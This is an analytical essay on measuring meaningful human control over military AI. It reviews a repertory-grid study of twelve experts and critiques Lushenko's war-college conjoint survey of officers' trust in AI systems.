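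For *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (2025), van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince interviewed twelve experts from the Netherlands and Australia on the subject. The interviews took place between March and May 2024 and lasted two hours each. Four of the experts worked in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and one in the military. All had more than ten years of experience.

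The interviewers presented eight systems:

- a car with a human driver
- a Reaper drone that a crew flies remotely
- a loitering munition that hunts for a particular radar signal and cannot be recalled
- a hypothetical mini-drone that finds and kills a person by face recognition
- a robot that takes instructions through a large language model
- a robot teammate, illustrated with a clip from a *Terminator* film
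- a computer virus modelled on Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges
- a "cogwar agent" that spreads disinformation on social media and learns to persuade

The psychologist George Kelly introduced this method, the repertory grid, in 1955 to study how individuals see the world. The interviewer shows three items and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. In the practice round, an expert might say that a cat and a dog are suitable as pets and an elephant is not, which gives a scale from "suitable as a pet" to "not suitable". With the military systems, an expert might separate the Reaper, which its crew controls continuously, from the two weapons that people control only before launch. The expert makes comparisons until no new scales emerge, then rates all eight systems on every scale from 1 to 5. The researchers learn which distinctions the experts themselves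 draw, whereas a questionnaire would have supplied the distinctions in advance.

The experts produced 156 scales and 1,248 ratings. The researchers first ran a principal component analysis, which replaces many scales with a few composite ones. For example, if the systems that score high on "continuous control" also score high on "human in the loop", one composite can replace both scales. Seven composites accounted for 42, 28, 14, 7, 4, 3 and 2 per cent of the variation. Ratings of eight systems can never need more than seven composites, so the number of composites is not evidence about control. But the first two accounted for 70 per cent of the variation, about twice what random ratings would have produced, so the experts' ratings had a common structure even though their wording varied.

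On a map of these two composites, the language-model robot lay close to the robot teammate, and the radar-hunting munition close to the face-recognition drone. The virus and the disinformation agent formed a looser pair. Systems are close together on the map if the experts described them in similar terms. The interviewers did not ask the experts to rate how much control they thought people had over each system. Without those ratings, nobody can check which of the 156 scales rise and fall with meaningful human control, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to build a measure.

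The researchers then grouped scales that seemed to mean the same thing. One researcher proposed a grouping and another refined it until they agreed. They combined 111 of the original 156 scales into 17 shared ones. Another 26 were unique to one expert, and the researchers set aside the remaining 19 as unclear. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of the ratings, averaged over the eight systems. A low spread means that the experts who used a scale gave each system similar ratings.

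| Shared scale | From | To | Mentions | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low | High | 16 | 1.3 |
| Destructiveness | No physical force | Physical force | 14 | 1.0 |
| Timing of control | Continuous | Set and forget | 12 | 0.7 |
| Embodiment | Virtual | Physical | 11 | 0.6 |
| Trust | Hard to develop | Easy to develop | 7 | 1.4 |
| Human involvement | In the loop | Out of the loop | 6 | 0.8 |
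| Military status | Military | Civilian | 6 | 0.9 |
| Situation awareness | Human needs much | Human needs little | 6 | 1.1 |
| Distance from operator to system | Close | Far | 6 | 0.7 |
| Instructions | Very precise | Open | 6 | 1.0 |
| Lethality | Non-lethal | Lethal | 4 | 0.5 |
| Moral sensitivity | Insensitive | Sensitive | 4 | 1.4 |
| Training | Little needed | Much needed | 3 | 1.4 |
| Team membership | Part of team | Not part of team | 3 | 2.1 |
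| Regulation | Low | High | 3 | 0.6 |
| Environment | Predictable | Unpredictable | 2 | 0.7 |
| Ability to abort | Always | Very limited | 2 | 0.6 |

The experts agreed most on concrete features, such as whether a system is lethal, has a physical body or leaves room for control after launch. They agreed less on autonomy, although they mentioned it most often. Some raised it more than once, so it has more mentions than there were experts. Ratings for trust were spread twice as widely as those for timing of control. The spread for team membership is close to the maximum possible for three sets of ratings, which is about 2.3. The lower rows are based on very little data, and the apparent agreement about the ability to abort comes from only two sets of ratings.

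The researchers measured how much the experts' vocabularies overlapped by dividing, for each pair of experts, the number of scales the two shared by the number of different scales they used between them. The average was 0.1755, about what two experts with ten scales each would score if they shared three. No scale was common to all twelve. Van Diggelen and colleagues say they know of no other repertory-grid study with a comparable figure, so they cannot tell whether this overlap is unusually low.

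The experts may also agree more than the low overlap suggests. An expert who never mentioned the ability to abort may still consider it essential, and might have said so if asked. The method draws the sets of three at random, so experts who think alike could name different scales because they compared different systems.

The interviewers added one scale, from morally permissible to morally wrong. On average, the experts rated the disinformation agent the most morally wrong and the face-recognition drone second, but their ratings varied widely. Some objected to the drone because they expected its face recognition to be unreliable, while others saw no fundamental difference between it and the radar-hunting munition. Some thought working with a robot as a teammate keeps people closely involved, while others worried that open-ended instructions could make it unclear what people were authorising.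 Several wanted to know more about testing and conditions of use before judging. Because there were only eight systems, the researchers chose not to calculate which scales correlated with moral wrongness.

Their final product is a design map for engineers. It sorts the shared scales into six requirements that come from the problem or the users' goals, six that engineers choose, and three that follow from those choices. Lines connect requirements that affect one another. For example, a covert mission has to limit radio signals, which pushes designers towards more autonomy, and the operator of a highly autonomous system needs less awareness during the mission. Kwik, by contrast, treats awareness as the starting point for control. The two positions are compatible if the commander needs awareness before launch and the operator needs less of it afterwards, so any indicator of awareness has to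 specify when it is measured. The map does not show which combination of choices gives a person enough control.

### What twelve experts can show

Twelve participants is a normal number for a repertory-grid study, and earlier ones used six or nine. That is enough to show that respected specialists describe the same systems in very different terms, but too few to estimate how common any view is. Only one participant was military, so the study cannot show whether soldiers think about control differently from philosophers. The researchers list no lawyers among the participants, although much of the debate is about law.

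The choice of systems matters at least as much as the choice of people. None of the eight is a decision support system that nominates targets for a person to approve. Sorting systems in threes also brings out only their differences, so a feature that all eight share would never appear, however important it was for control. If the interviewers had included the same targeting tool with a diligent user and with a passive one, the experts might have produced scales for scrutiny or independent judgement, which are missing from the 17. A larger group could rate new systems on the shared scales and also rate how much control a person has over each system. That would show whether the scales keep their meaning and which of them matter for control.

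### Which attributes have a plausible indicator

The table matches attributes from these accounts with possible indicators. The indicators are suggestions, which none of the studies has tested.

| Attribute | Possible indicator | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on targets, area and time | Settings in the mission record | Whether the limits suited the place |
| Power to stop an attack | Share of stop orders that work, and how quickly | Whether anyone considered stopping |
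| Understanding of the system | Match between users' forecasts and its behaviour in trials | Situations that nobody tried |
| Knowledge of the surroundings | Correct answers about the scene during an exercise | Facts that nobody had |
| Response to decisive facts | Share of outcomes that change when testers change one such fact | Cases in which experts dispute the right answer |
| Choice between defensible options | How often users follow a randomly assigned recommendation | Whether they chose well |
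| Sense of responsibility | Only what people say or sign | Whether it affects what they do |
| Moral agency | None | Everything |

The table has no separate row for prediction because the forecasts already cover it, and none for accountability because it results from control. The indicators in the first two rows are the easiest to collect because they describe the weapon and its settings. The next four require staged trials with real users.

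## Why some researchers study trust instead

Trials of that kind are expensive, and researchers must first choose among rival definitions of control. Some avoid both difficulties by asking military users how much they trust AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) argues openly for studying trust instead, calling the debate over the two official standards a "conceptual and empirical morass" that he sets out to avoid. Lushenko teaches at the US Army War College, which educates senior officers, and wanted to know what makes such officers trust AI that advises on strategy.

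### Lushenko's argument

Lushenko has three complaints about meaningful human control and appropriate human judgement. First, writers use the terms interchangeably, although he thinks judgement concerns a commander's capacity to weigh a technology's merits and limits, while control concerns the time and place of a particular operation. Second, it is unclear how to measure either in decision-making. Third, neither has much international consensus or broad support for being written into the law of war.

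One researcher studies trust instead. Drawing on behavioural economics, he defines it as the decision to use a technology because the user perceives that it will perform reliably and as expected. Trust is usually defined as an attitude, and adding a decision brings the concept closer to reliance.

He gives several reasons for defining trust this way. Researchers can measure it and test it in experiments. The definition fits earlier research on trust in new technologies and resembles one the US Department of Defense adopted in 2022. It allows trust to vary with context, and it covers both what users expect of a system and how vulnerable they are if it fails. He concedes that trust is also a highly contested concept, and that people may not be able to trust machines the way they trust one another.

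Other researchers had already turned from control to trust. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) wrote that insisting on meaningful human control was "no longer an adequate response" to military AI. They described that insistence as a way to give people enough confidence to accept the technology. On this view, anything else that produced trust could replace control. But the ICRC wants human control because of a legal duty, which an army could fail to meet even if its officers trusted its software completely.

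### Defining control without a consensus

Consensus on a definition matters to diplomats because a treaty binds only the states that accept it, but an experiment needs only a clear definition. Lushenko shows this by picking one definition of trust while acknowledging that people dispute the concept. A researcher could do the same for control, for example by using the earlier definition, which requires knowledge, judgement and the power to stop a strike. The results would apply only to control in that sense, just as Lushenko's apply only to trust as he defines it.

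His article even contains a candidate definition, a list he quotes from the scholar Elke Schwarz to describe systems that a human supervises. The list includes adequate information about the target, the system and the context; a predictable and well-tested system; trained operators; and the potential for timely human intervention. Testers could define an indicator for most of these items.

The loose use of the two terms is no greater obstacle, since a researcher can choose one and keep to it. Lushenko's example is a 2024 British government statement that refers to "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". That sentence treats involvement as the means of exercising control and does not mention judgement.

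Lushenko may also understate how much agreement there is. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that the UN group probably changed its wording because some states found "meaningful human control" too politicised, and that the new phrases develop the same idea. Researchers also still use the old term. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, NATO's science organisation released a study of meaningful human control on 14 January 2026. That was 13 days before Lushenko's article appeared. The UN experts then agreed on wording in their text of September 2026, but not on a threshold.

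A better reason to study trust is that it avoids a dispute over definitions. Control is a standard that armies are judged against, so a definition of it can imply that some of them fall short. If a researcher decides that control requires a live link to the weapon, every army that uses missiles without one fails the test, and its government will dispute the definition. By contrast, an army doesn't break any rule if its officers rate their trust in an AI system at 2 out of 5. But researchers who study control could avoid much of the dispute by reporting results under two or three definitions and letting others decide how much control is enough.

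### Why trust is easier to measure

The complaint that nobody knows how to measure control in decision-making is largely fair. Trust looks easier to measure because researchers can ask people about it. Lushenko asked officers to rate their trust in various systems from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

He could also have asked the officers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much control a commander would have over each system. Those ratings would have been just as easy to collect and to test in an experiment, but few people would accept them as a measurement of control. Officers are good judges of whether they trust a system, but they can be quite wrong about whether they control it, for instance if a superior quietly ignores their refusals. Trust is easier to measure with a questionnaire because it is largely in the user's mind.

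There is good reason to ask people about trust, but their answers do not measure human control. Similarly, a hospital that cannot tell whether its patients are recovering may learn something useful by asking whether they are satisfied, but it still will not know who is recovering.

Most of Lushenko's other reasons for studying trust apply equally well to studying control. Earlier research exists on both subjects, and the Department of Defense has adopted official wording on human judgement as well as on trust. Context is an odd reason to prefer trust, because the US government appeals to context to defend the word "appropriate". The link to earlier research on trust is also weaker than it appears. Lushenko lists "calibrated trust" among other scholars' names for what he studies, but trust is not calibrated when a user mistakenly perceives a system as reliable.

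Research on trust addresses a different question from the two official standards. Lushenko says that trust in his sense depends on expected performance and anticipated vulnerability rather than on perceptions of legitimacy or rightful conduct. When an officer approves a strike on a building, the families inside are the most vulnerable to an error, but their vulnerability affects the officer's trust only as far as the officer takes it into account. The official standards are about rightful conduct, because they concern who may decide to use force and on what basis.

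Researchers who study trust still have to define control. His survey describes each system as manual, fully autonomous or shared between human and machine, so control is one of the features that may affect trust. Perry's *Trust but Verify*, a US Air Force paper on language models, treats control as one of three parts of trust, alongside character and competence, so scoring trust this way requires scoring control first.

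### Trust has measurement problems of its own

Lushenko defines trust as a decision but measures it with a rating, and the two can differ. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, his earlier summary of the same survey, describes trust as a belief that a system will perform as expected. A rating can measure a belief more directly than it can measure a decision.

People sometimes support the use of AI that they do not trust. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) asked 1,008 US citizens whether they supported the use of AI in settings such as armed drones, surgery and police surveillance, and separately whether they trusted it. Support exceeded trust, most clearly for police surveillance. The reasons included a fear of missing out, a belief that the benefits outweighed the risks, and a hope that later versions would be more trustworthy. Lushenko,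 who co-wrote that study, warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) that officers can also approve systems they do not trust. A trust rating alone would not reveal that such an officer had decided to use the system.

Kreps and colleagues also defined trust differently, as a person's willingness to make themselves vulnerable to a technology because they judge its intentions or values to be similar to their own. A user could think a targeting system highly reliable and still not trust it in that sense. So although both studies used a five-point scale, their overlapping teams set out to measure different things, which they both called trust.

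The wider field has problems much like those he finds in the debate on control. Raees and Papangelis report that researchers use "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably and have no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance. Their search produced 729 results, but only 22 studies met their criteria, which included an objective measure of whether people relied on AI when they should. Those 22 studies used three conceptions of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them studied novices.

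Researchers also disagree about what trust is. Some studies of programmers measure trust by the share of AI-written code that a programmer accepts. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) rejects that measure because accepting code is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. By the same reasoning, a decision to use a technology would not count as trust. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, finds confusion between trust, a psychological state, and trustworthiness, a property of the system. The two officers in the earlier example use equally trustworthy software, regardless of how each of them feels about it.

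*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) notes that many trust questionnaires have not consistently undergone rigorous validation, including checks that they work the same way for different groups. If captains take "strong trust" to mean they would try a system, and colonels take it to mean they would stake lives on it, comparing their average scores is misleading.

Results can also depend on what researchers ask about. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, against 25 per cent of Americans. They also cite a study of attitudes to robots in which US participants were the most positive. Both findings may be correct, since robots and AI are different things, but they could support different predictions about which army will accept military AI more readily.

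These problems don't make trust impossible to measure, and better scales and clearer definitions would help, as they would for control. But the problems weaken the argument for studying trust instead because control is contested and hard to measure.

### High trust without control, and the reverse

Even if researchers solved all these problems and could measure trust perfectly, they could not use it to tell whether an officer was in control. The table describes four officers who each judge targets that software recommends.

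| Trust rating | Officer in control | Officer not in control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | Checks every file, and has found that the software is nearly always right | Approves every file unread, because the software is nearly always right |
| 2 out of 5 | Has found several errors, and checks every file more carefully as a result | Doubts many recommendations, but a superior overrides every refusal |

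The diligent and passive officers in the top row trust the software equally and for the same reason, its record. The two officers in the bottom row have equally low trust, which leads one to exercise more control but makes no difference to what the other can achieve. An investigator can use the trust rating to identify an officer's row, but needs to know the column to assess control.

Trust might still serve as a rough guide to control if the two usually rose and fell together, but the evidence is mixed. Officers in Lushenko's survey trusted systems with some human control more than fully autonomous ones. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) found that giving users more to do can lower their trust. In the first experiment, a simulated system drew boxes around objects in photographs. Participants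 who corrected the boxes trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than participants who did not. The difference did not appear in a task with no single right answer, where participants adjusted lists of words that indicated the topic of a text.

The corrections in that first experiment did not change the system, although some participants believed they did. The result suggests that people who spend time correcting a system's errors, as a diligent officer might, may come to trust it less. It does not show how trust changes when people gain real power over a system.

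### Davidovic's and Wood's doubts about human control

Some philosophers doubt the value of human control on other grounds, without proposing trust as a replacement. Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, argues that some weapons, such as fast ship defences, work better without a person approving each action. If the person is there for safety, it is hard to justify keeping them when they make the system less safe. This argument depends on evidence about each system and leaves open whether people should have control for other reasons, such as responsibility or dignity.

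Davidovic also sees no significant moral difference between picking one target and describing which targets to attack within a marked area, provided the information is equally good. On this view, the choice should depend on which arrangement works better.

In another argument, which bears directly on measurement, Davidovic imagines software that recognises legitimate targets better than people do. During tests, staff keep rejecting correct recommendations when the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but is not one. The developers remove the misleading information from the display, and the staff then correctly accept the recommendations. Davidovic doubts that people exercise meaningful control over a system that developers have adjusted until its users agree with it.

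Most measures of trust would record that change as an improvement, even though it reduces the staff's control. The staff follow the advice more often, they would probably rate the software more highly, and their trust matches its performance in the tests. But if the object beside the target is one day a real school bus, the screen will no longer show the information that might have made someone stop the strike.

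The example is imaginary, and Davidovic gives no figures on how often developers make such changes. But it suggests that testers who plant errors should find out what information the developers removed from the display, and include errors that only this information would reveal.

Wood rejects a narrower claim, that control requires a person to supervise or approve each attack as it happens. This rule would forbid missile defences that armed forces already use. If each strike counts as a separate attack, the rule could even forbid a munition that splits into several warheads. Wood calls such requirements bans in disguise. Control can instead come from limits that people set before they launch a weapon.

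One of Wood's examples is a weapon whose radar, acoustic and seismic sensors can distinguish tanks from cars but not from heavy farm or construction machinery. An operator who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites and use it over farmland only at night, when enemy tanks may be in the fields but tractors are very unlikely to be. The operator controls the weapon well because they do not trust it to recognise a tractor. An investigator could check this kind of control by comparing the limits on the mission with the weapon's known weaknesses, without asking anyone about trust.

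Wood's account would need additions before anyone could use it as a measure. It assumes that the people involved act in good faith, but an investigator has to find out whether they do. It also implies that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and exercises it negligently. An investigator using this definition would therefore need to measure separately how carefully people used their control.

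Both philosophers still want people to have a real say over weapons and try to specify where they can exercise it. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) calls for a careful taxonomy of the ways people can control AI. Lushenko responds to the same confusion in the opposite way.

### What trust can explain

Trust is still worth studying because it affects whether people use a system, override it or neglect it. Officers test, introduce and manage military AI, so their trust matters. Lushenko cites research showing that new technologies can disappoint when their users distrust them. Brookings gives the example of distrust slowing the approval of targets, which can affect the outcome of a war. But Konaev and colleagues warn that too much trust in a limited or untested system leads to over-reliance.

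Too little trust may be the more pressing problem in some settings. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study that found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's advice reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. If that pattern is common, a headquarters that warns its officers against the software to prevent rubber-stamping could do harm. For example, the officers might reject a correct warning that a building is a hospital.

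Trust ratings are most useful alongside evidence of what officers do. Suppose an officer rejects none of ten errors planted in an exercise. If the officer's trust rating is high, such as 5, a demonstration of the software's typical mistakes might lead to more careful checking. If the rating is low, such as 2, the cause probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in the number of files per hour or in a superior who punishes delay, and a lesson about the software would change little. An investigator who had only the high rating would not know there was a problem, because a diligent officer might have given the same answer.

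## The war-college experiment: what senior officers' trust scores show

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military draws its generals and admirals from this group of officers. He varied the features of a military AI system, including the degree of human control, so the results seem directly relevant to the two official standards.

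### How the experiment worked

In a conjoint experiment, people judge descriptions that differ in several features at once, much as buyers compare cars that differ in price, size and colour. The method first became popular in marketing. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 14,000 surveys use it each year. In the most common version, people choose between two descriptions. Lushenko instead showed officers one description at a time and asked them to rate it.

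The officers first had to imagine a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI technology against an equally powerful enemy. Each then read a profile of the technology with nine attributes:

- platform: ground, air or space
- purpose: strikes, or a non-lethal task such as collecting intelligence, relaying communications or protecting troops
- precision: moderate, substantial or maximum
- autonomy: manual, shared between human and machine, or full
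- civilian casualties: from 0–2 upwards
- soldiers saved: from 0–2 upwards
- contribution to the mission: low, medium or high
- regulation: none, US or international
- another country that has adopted the technology: China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia

A computer picked the option for each attribute at random, with equal probability. One profile might describe a fully autonomous aircraft that carries out strikes with maximum precision, causes 20–22 civilian casualties and operates under no regulation. Each officer rated nine profiles, one at a time, from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so a 3 became 0.5.

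The random draw lets a researcher isolate the effect of one attribute. Among real weapons, the autonomous ones might also be the newest and most lethal, making it impossible to tell which feature put officers off. In the survey, profiles with full autonomy and profiles with shared control had, on average, the same mix of other attributes, so a systematic difference between their ratings must come from the level of autonomy described.

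Lushenko calculated two statistics. The marginal mean of an option is the average rating of all profiles that included it. The average marginal component effect is the average change in rating when one attribute switches from a baseline option to another, while the other attributes vary as they did in the survey. For autonomy, the baseline was shared control, which had a marginal mean of .68. Full autonomy had a marginal mean of .59, so the effect of switching to it was −.09.

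The officers rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5 rather than answering yes or no, so an effect of −.09 means that the average rating fell by 9 per cent of the scale's length, or about a third of a point. Lushenko describes such effects as changes in the probability of trust, but this one does not mean that nine officers in a hundred stopped trusting the system.

### What raised and lowered trust

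Brookings reports nearly 100 high-quality responses, which produced more than 800 ratings, or roughly 270 for each of the three levels of autonomy. Nine ratings from one officer tend to be similar, so they carry less information than ratings from nine different officers. Lushenko adjusted his margins of error for this.

The table gives the marginal means he reports, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The last column shows each mean converted back to the scale the officers used.

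| What the profile said | Mean trust (0 to 1) | 95% interval | On the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | .70 | .67–.73 | 3.8 |
| Shared human-machine control | .68 | .65–.71 | 3.7 |
| Intelligence collection | .68 | .64–.72 | 3.7 |
| High contribution to the mission | .67 | .64–.70 | 3.7 |
| International regulation | .67 | .64–.70 | 3.7 |
| US regulation | .66 | .63–.69 | 3.6 |
| Protection of troops | .66 | .62–.69 | 3.6 |
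| Substantial precision | .62 | .59–.65 | 3.5 |
| Moderate precision | .59 | .56–.63 | 3.4 |
| Full autonomy | .59 | .56–.62 | 3.4 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | .58 | .54–.61 | 3.3 |
| Greatest risk to civilians | .47 | .43–.50 | 2.9 |

The intervals for shared control and full autonomy do not overlap. If autonomy did not affect trust, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand surveys. The same is true of the .11 gain in trust from moderate to maximum precision and of the study's largest effect, a .31 drop in trust when civilian casualties rose from 0–2 to the highest level. International regulation raised trust by about .09 compared with no regulation.

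The intervals account only for chance variation in which officers were sampled from a pool of similar officers. Brookings describes the respondents as a convenience sample, meaning people the researcher could reach rather than a random selection, and warns that they do not represent the US military, or even its Army and Navy.

The size of an effect depends on how far apart the researcher sets the options, so the drop of .31 does not show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about human control. One officer wrote of distrusting any system that could cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save at most two soldiers. If the casualties had ranged only from two to ten, the effect would probably have been much smaller.

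Lushenko stresses international regulation, but the officers trusted systems under US regulation almost as much as those under international regulation, and the difference was not statistically significant. The result is better evidence that officers want some oversight than that they want international oversight. Neither the platform nor the other country using the technology made a clear difference to their trust, even when that country was China or Russia.

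Some of the smaller findings are less reliable. Lushenko counts a result as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in ten, while many researchers require less than one in twenty. With around twenty effects to test, about two would pass his threshold by chance. Officers who think Congress should approve the military's use of AI trust the technology more, but this finding passes only at his looser threshold. It is also a correlation, because Lushenko could not randomly assign officers' opinions.

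### More control did not always mean more trust

The officers trusted shared control most, manual operation less, and full autonomy least. Manual operation's score differed significantly from both of the others. Lushenko interprets this as a tension over how much oversight is right. The officers may also have expected a manually operated system to be slow, or to gain little from its AI. Because trust peaked at an intermediate level of control, nobody can infer the amount of control from a trust score, even in the officers' own judgement of these profiles.

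Officers also seem willing to trade control for accuracy. Moving from shared control to full autonomy lowered trust scores by .09, while moving from moderate to maximum precision raised them by .11. If the two effects add up, officers would trust a fully autonomous system with maximum precision about as much as a moderately precise one under shared control. One officer described such a trade, asking for more than 95 per cent accuracy from strike systems that have no human to hold accountable.

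That exchange makes sense for trust, which depends on expected performance, but less sense for a standard. Under Article 36's wording, for instance, an attack that no person controls fails the standard no matter how accurate the weapon is.

Lushenko found that trust fell by a further .12 when a profile combined full autonomy with strikes. Shared control raised trust by about .10 or .11 for non-lethal tasks. Officers therefore seem to care most about human control over strikes, the cases the official standards were written for, and an overall average does not show this.

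### Human control was an input

Lushenko varied the level of autonomy and recorded the officers' trust ratings. No officer operated a system, received a recommendation or had a chance to stop a strike, so the survey contains no instance of human control to measure.

The experiment provides good evidence that senior officers prefer systems described as leaving people some control. Their written comments support this. One wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision", and another expressed distrust of autonomous systems without human oversight. This matters to governments because officers who want control may be more willing to demand it from suppliers and staff. But the same officers might still fail to exercise it, for example by approving a long list of targets late at night without reading it.

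The description is also too coarse to separate real control from its appearance. A profile with shared control fits both the diligent officer's headquarters and the passive officer's, since in both, software recommends and a human approves. A respondent who gives such a system a 4 is presumably imagining someone more like the diligent officer, but nothing in the profile shows whether that is right.

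Researchers could reverse the design and measure control as the outcome. They might randomly vary the time per file, the number of files and whether an impatient superior is present, then record how many planted errors officers reject and whether those rejections stand. This would show which working conditions weaken control. Lushenko's design shows which descriptions of control reassure people, and a supplier could use that knowledge to win officers' trust without giving them any more influence over a strike.

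### What the officers were rating

Lushenko defines trust as a decision, but the officers recorded only an attitude, and an average attitude is weak evidence of how many of them would use the system. A mean of .59 could come from a group in which nearly everyone answers 3 or 4, or from a group sharply divided over whether to use it, in which 59 per cent answer 5 and the rest answer 1.

Lushenko's warning that officers can approve AI they do not trust comes from a separate experiment, which he ran at the same colleges in the same month. Officers rated trust and support separately, and they supported battlefield AI under machine oversight significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko offers a possible reason in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke. He says military culture has taught senior officers to support AI they do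 not trust, because their leaders present AI as essential for staying ahead of an adversary.

The ratings may reflect more than expected performance. Lushenko says that trust, as he defines it, does not depend on whether conduct is seen as rightful. Yet civilian casualties affected the ratings more than anything else, and Brookings concludes that moral considerations greatly shape trust. An officer could expect a system to perform exactly as its makers promise and still give it a 1 out of disgust, knowing it will kill hundreds of civilians. Regulation raises a similar doubt, since a treaty does not in itself make a sensor more accurate.

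These effects could also reflect judgments about reliability. Officers may take heavy civilian casualties as a sign that the system misidentifies targets, and regulation as a sign that somebody has tested it. A single question about trust cannot distinguish such judgments from general approval or disapproval. Separate questions about reliability, approval and willingness to use the system would have helped. If the answers to all four questions always rose and fell together, the officers were probably giving a general verdict on each profile.

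The profiles also removed much of the uncertainty that makes trust necessary by stating how many civilians were harmed and how much the technology contributed to the mission. An officer deciding whether to trust a targeting system before a strike has none of this information.

### From the battlefield to the war room

The title and conclusions of Lushenko's article concern AI that advises on strategy, for example during a crisis that might escalate. But the profiles describe something closer to equipment, a platform on the ground, in the air or in space that Army forces use for strikes or to relay communications. No profile mentions advising a president or deciding whether to go to war.

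Lushenko first presented the data as evidence about the battlefield. A flyer for a seminar at the Australian National University, *Battlefield Trust for Human-Machine Teaming* (2024), describes the October 2023 survey as a study of trust in teams of soldiers and machines. The Brookings article of the same year also refers to the battlefield. By June 2025, when Lushenko presented the survey at a British International Studies Association conference, the subject had become trust in AI for strategic-level decision-making.

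Researchers can legitimately use old data for a new purpose, and Lushenko defends doing so here. He argues that ground forces are decisive in a large war, so the scenario has strategic stakes. Senior officers are responsible for connecting tactical operations with strategic aims, and he thinks they probably apply the same considerations at every level. He cites a study in which senior British officers considered largely similar factors when judging AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions. He also invites anyone who disagrees to repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

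His own separate experiment gives some reason to disagree. It varied the level of decision, and officers responded to it. Compared with a baseline group, whose scenario specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight, trust was 18.8 per cent lower for strategic AI under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent lower for strategic AI under human oversight. Officers may well consider precision, oversight and harm at every level but weigh them differently, or start with less trust, when the software advises on strategy. The conjoint results are therefore firmer evidence about battlefield technology than about strategic AI.

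The fit is poor for decision support systems in another way. Precision has a clear meaning for a munition or for software that identifies vehicles, but it is much less clear what maximum precision would mean for a recommendation to blockade a port, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

### How well the method holds up

To check whether officers answered consistently, Lushenko showed them one profile twice, before and after the nine main ones. Their two answers agreed 87 per cent of the time. Clayton and colleagues found that people who choose between the same two profiles twice within moments make the same choice only about 75 per cent of the time, while random choices would match 50 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because a rating from 1 to 5 offers more ways to disagree than a choice between two options. If Lushenko counted only identical ratings as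 agreement, this difference, if anything, makes 87 per cent stronger evidence of consistency.

Some officers may have remembered their first answer. Lushenko also treated completion times between one and ten minutes as a sign of attention. With eleven profiles, ten minutes allows less than a minute for each, and one minute allows about five seconds, hardly longer than the passive officer spends on a file. His results held when he took attention and consistency into account. But consistency is evidence of reliability, not validity, because an officer who rated approval instead of trust would also give the same answer twice.

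The unrealistic profiles are a more serious problem. Lushenko acknowledges that combining features at random can produce a profile in which a communications relay causes mass civilian casualties. He replies that such profiles resemble the uncertainty of military planning, which opaque AI makes worse. This reply is not very persuasive, because planners are unsure which plausible outcome will occur, whereas the profiles present implausible outcomes as facts.

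Odd profiles affect the averages. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) points out that the average effect of one attribute depends on how often the options of the other attributes occur, and that most researchers give every profile equal weight. Suppose full autonomy lowers trust by .18 for strikes and by .06 for everything else. If a quarter of the profiles describe strikes, the average effect is −.09. If half of them do, it is −.12, even with the officers' opinions unchanged. Lushenko's average treats every combination as equally common, which is not true of any army's equipment.

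He acknowledges other limits. He surveyed the officers only once, so he cannot say how their trust will change as AI improves. A questionnaire does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis, and the results may not hold in other countries. He argues that the method suits small, hard-to-reach groups because each person gives many answers. He adds that it captures several considerations at once and makes it harder for respondents to give merely the socially acceptable answer. He calls the sample a hard test, since older officers may be inclined to distrust new technology.

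Age and rank seem to matter. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets. According to Brookings, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission. The people who will operate these systems may therefore be less wary of them than their commanders are, and a commander who assumes that subordinates share the same doubts could overestimate how closely they check the output.

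### The public in nine countries

A much larger survey found a similar dislike of full autonomy among the public. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on a January 2026 Ipsos poll of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Three uses were lethal and three were not, and each set ranged from supporting a decision to acting alone.

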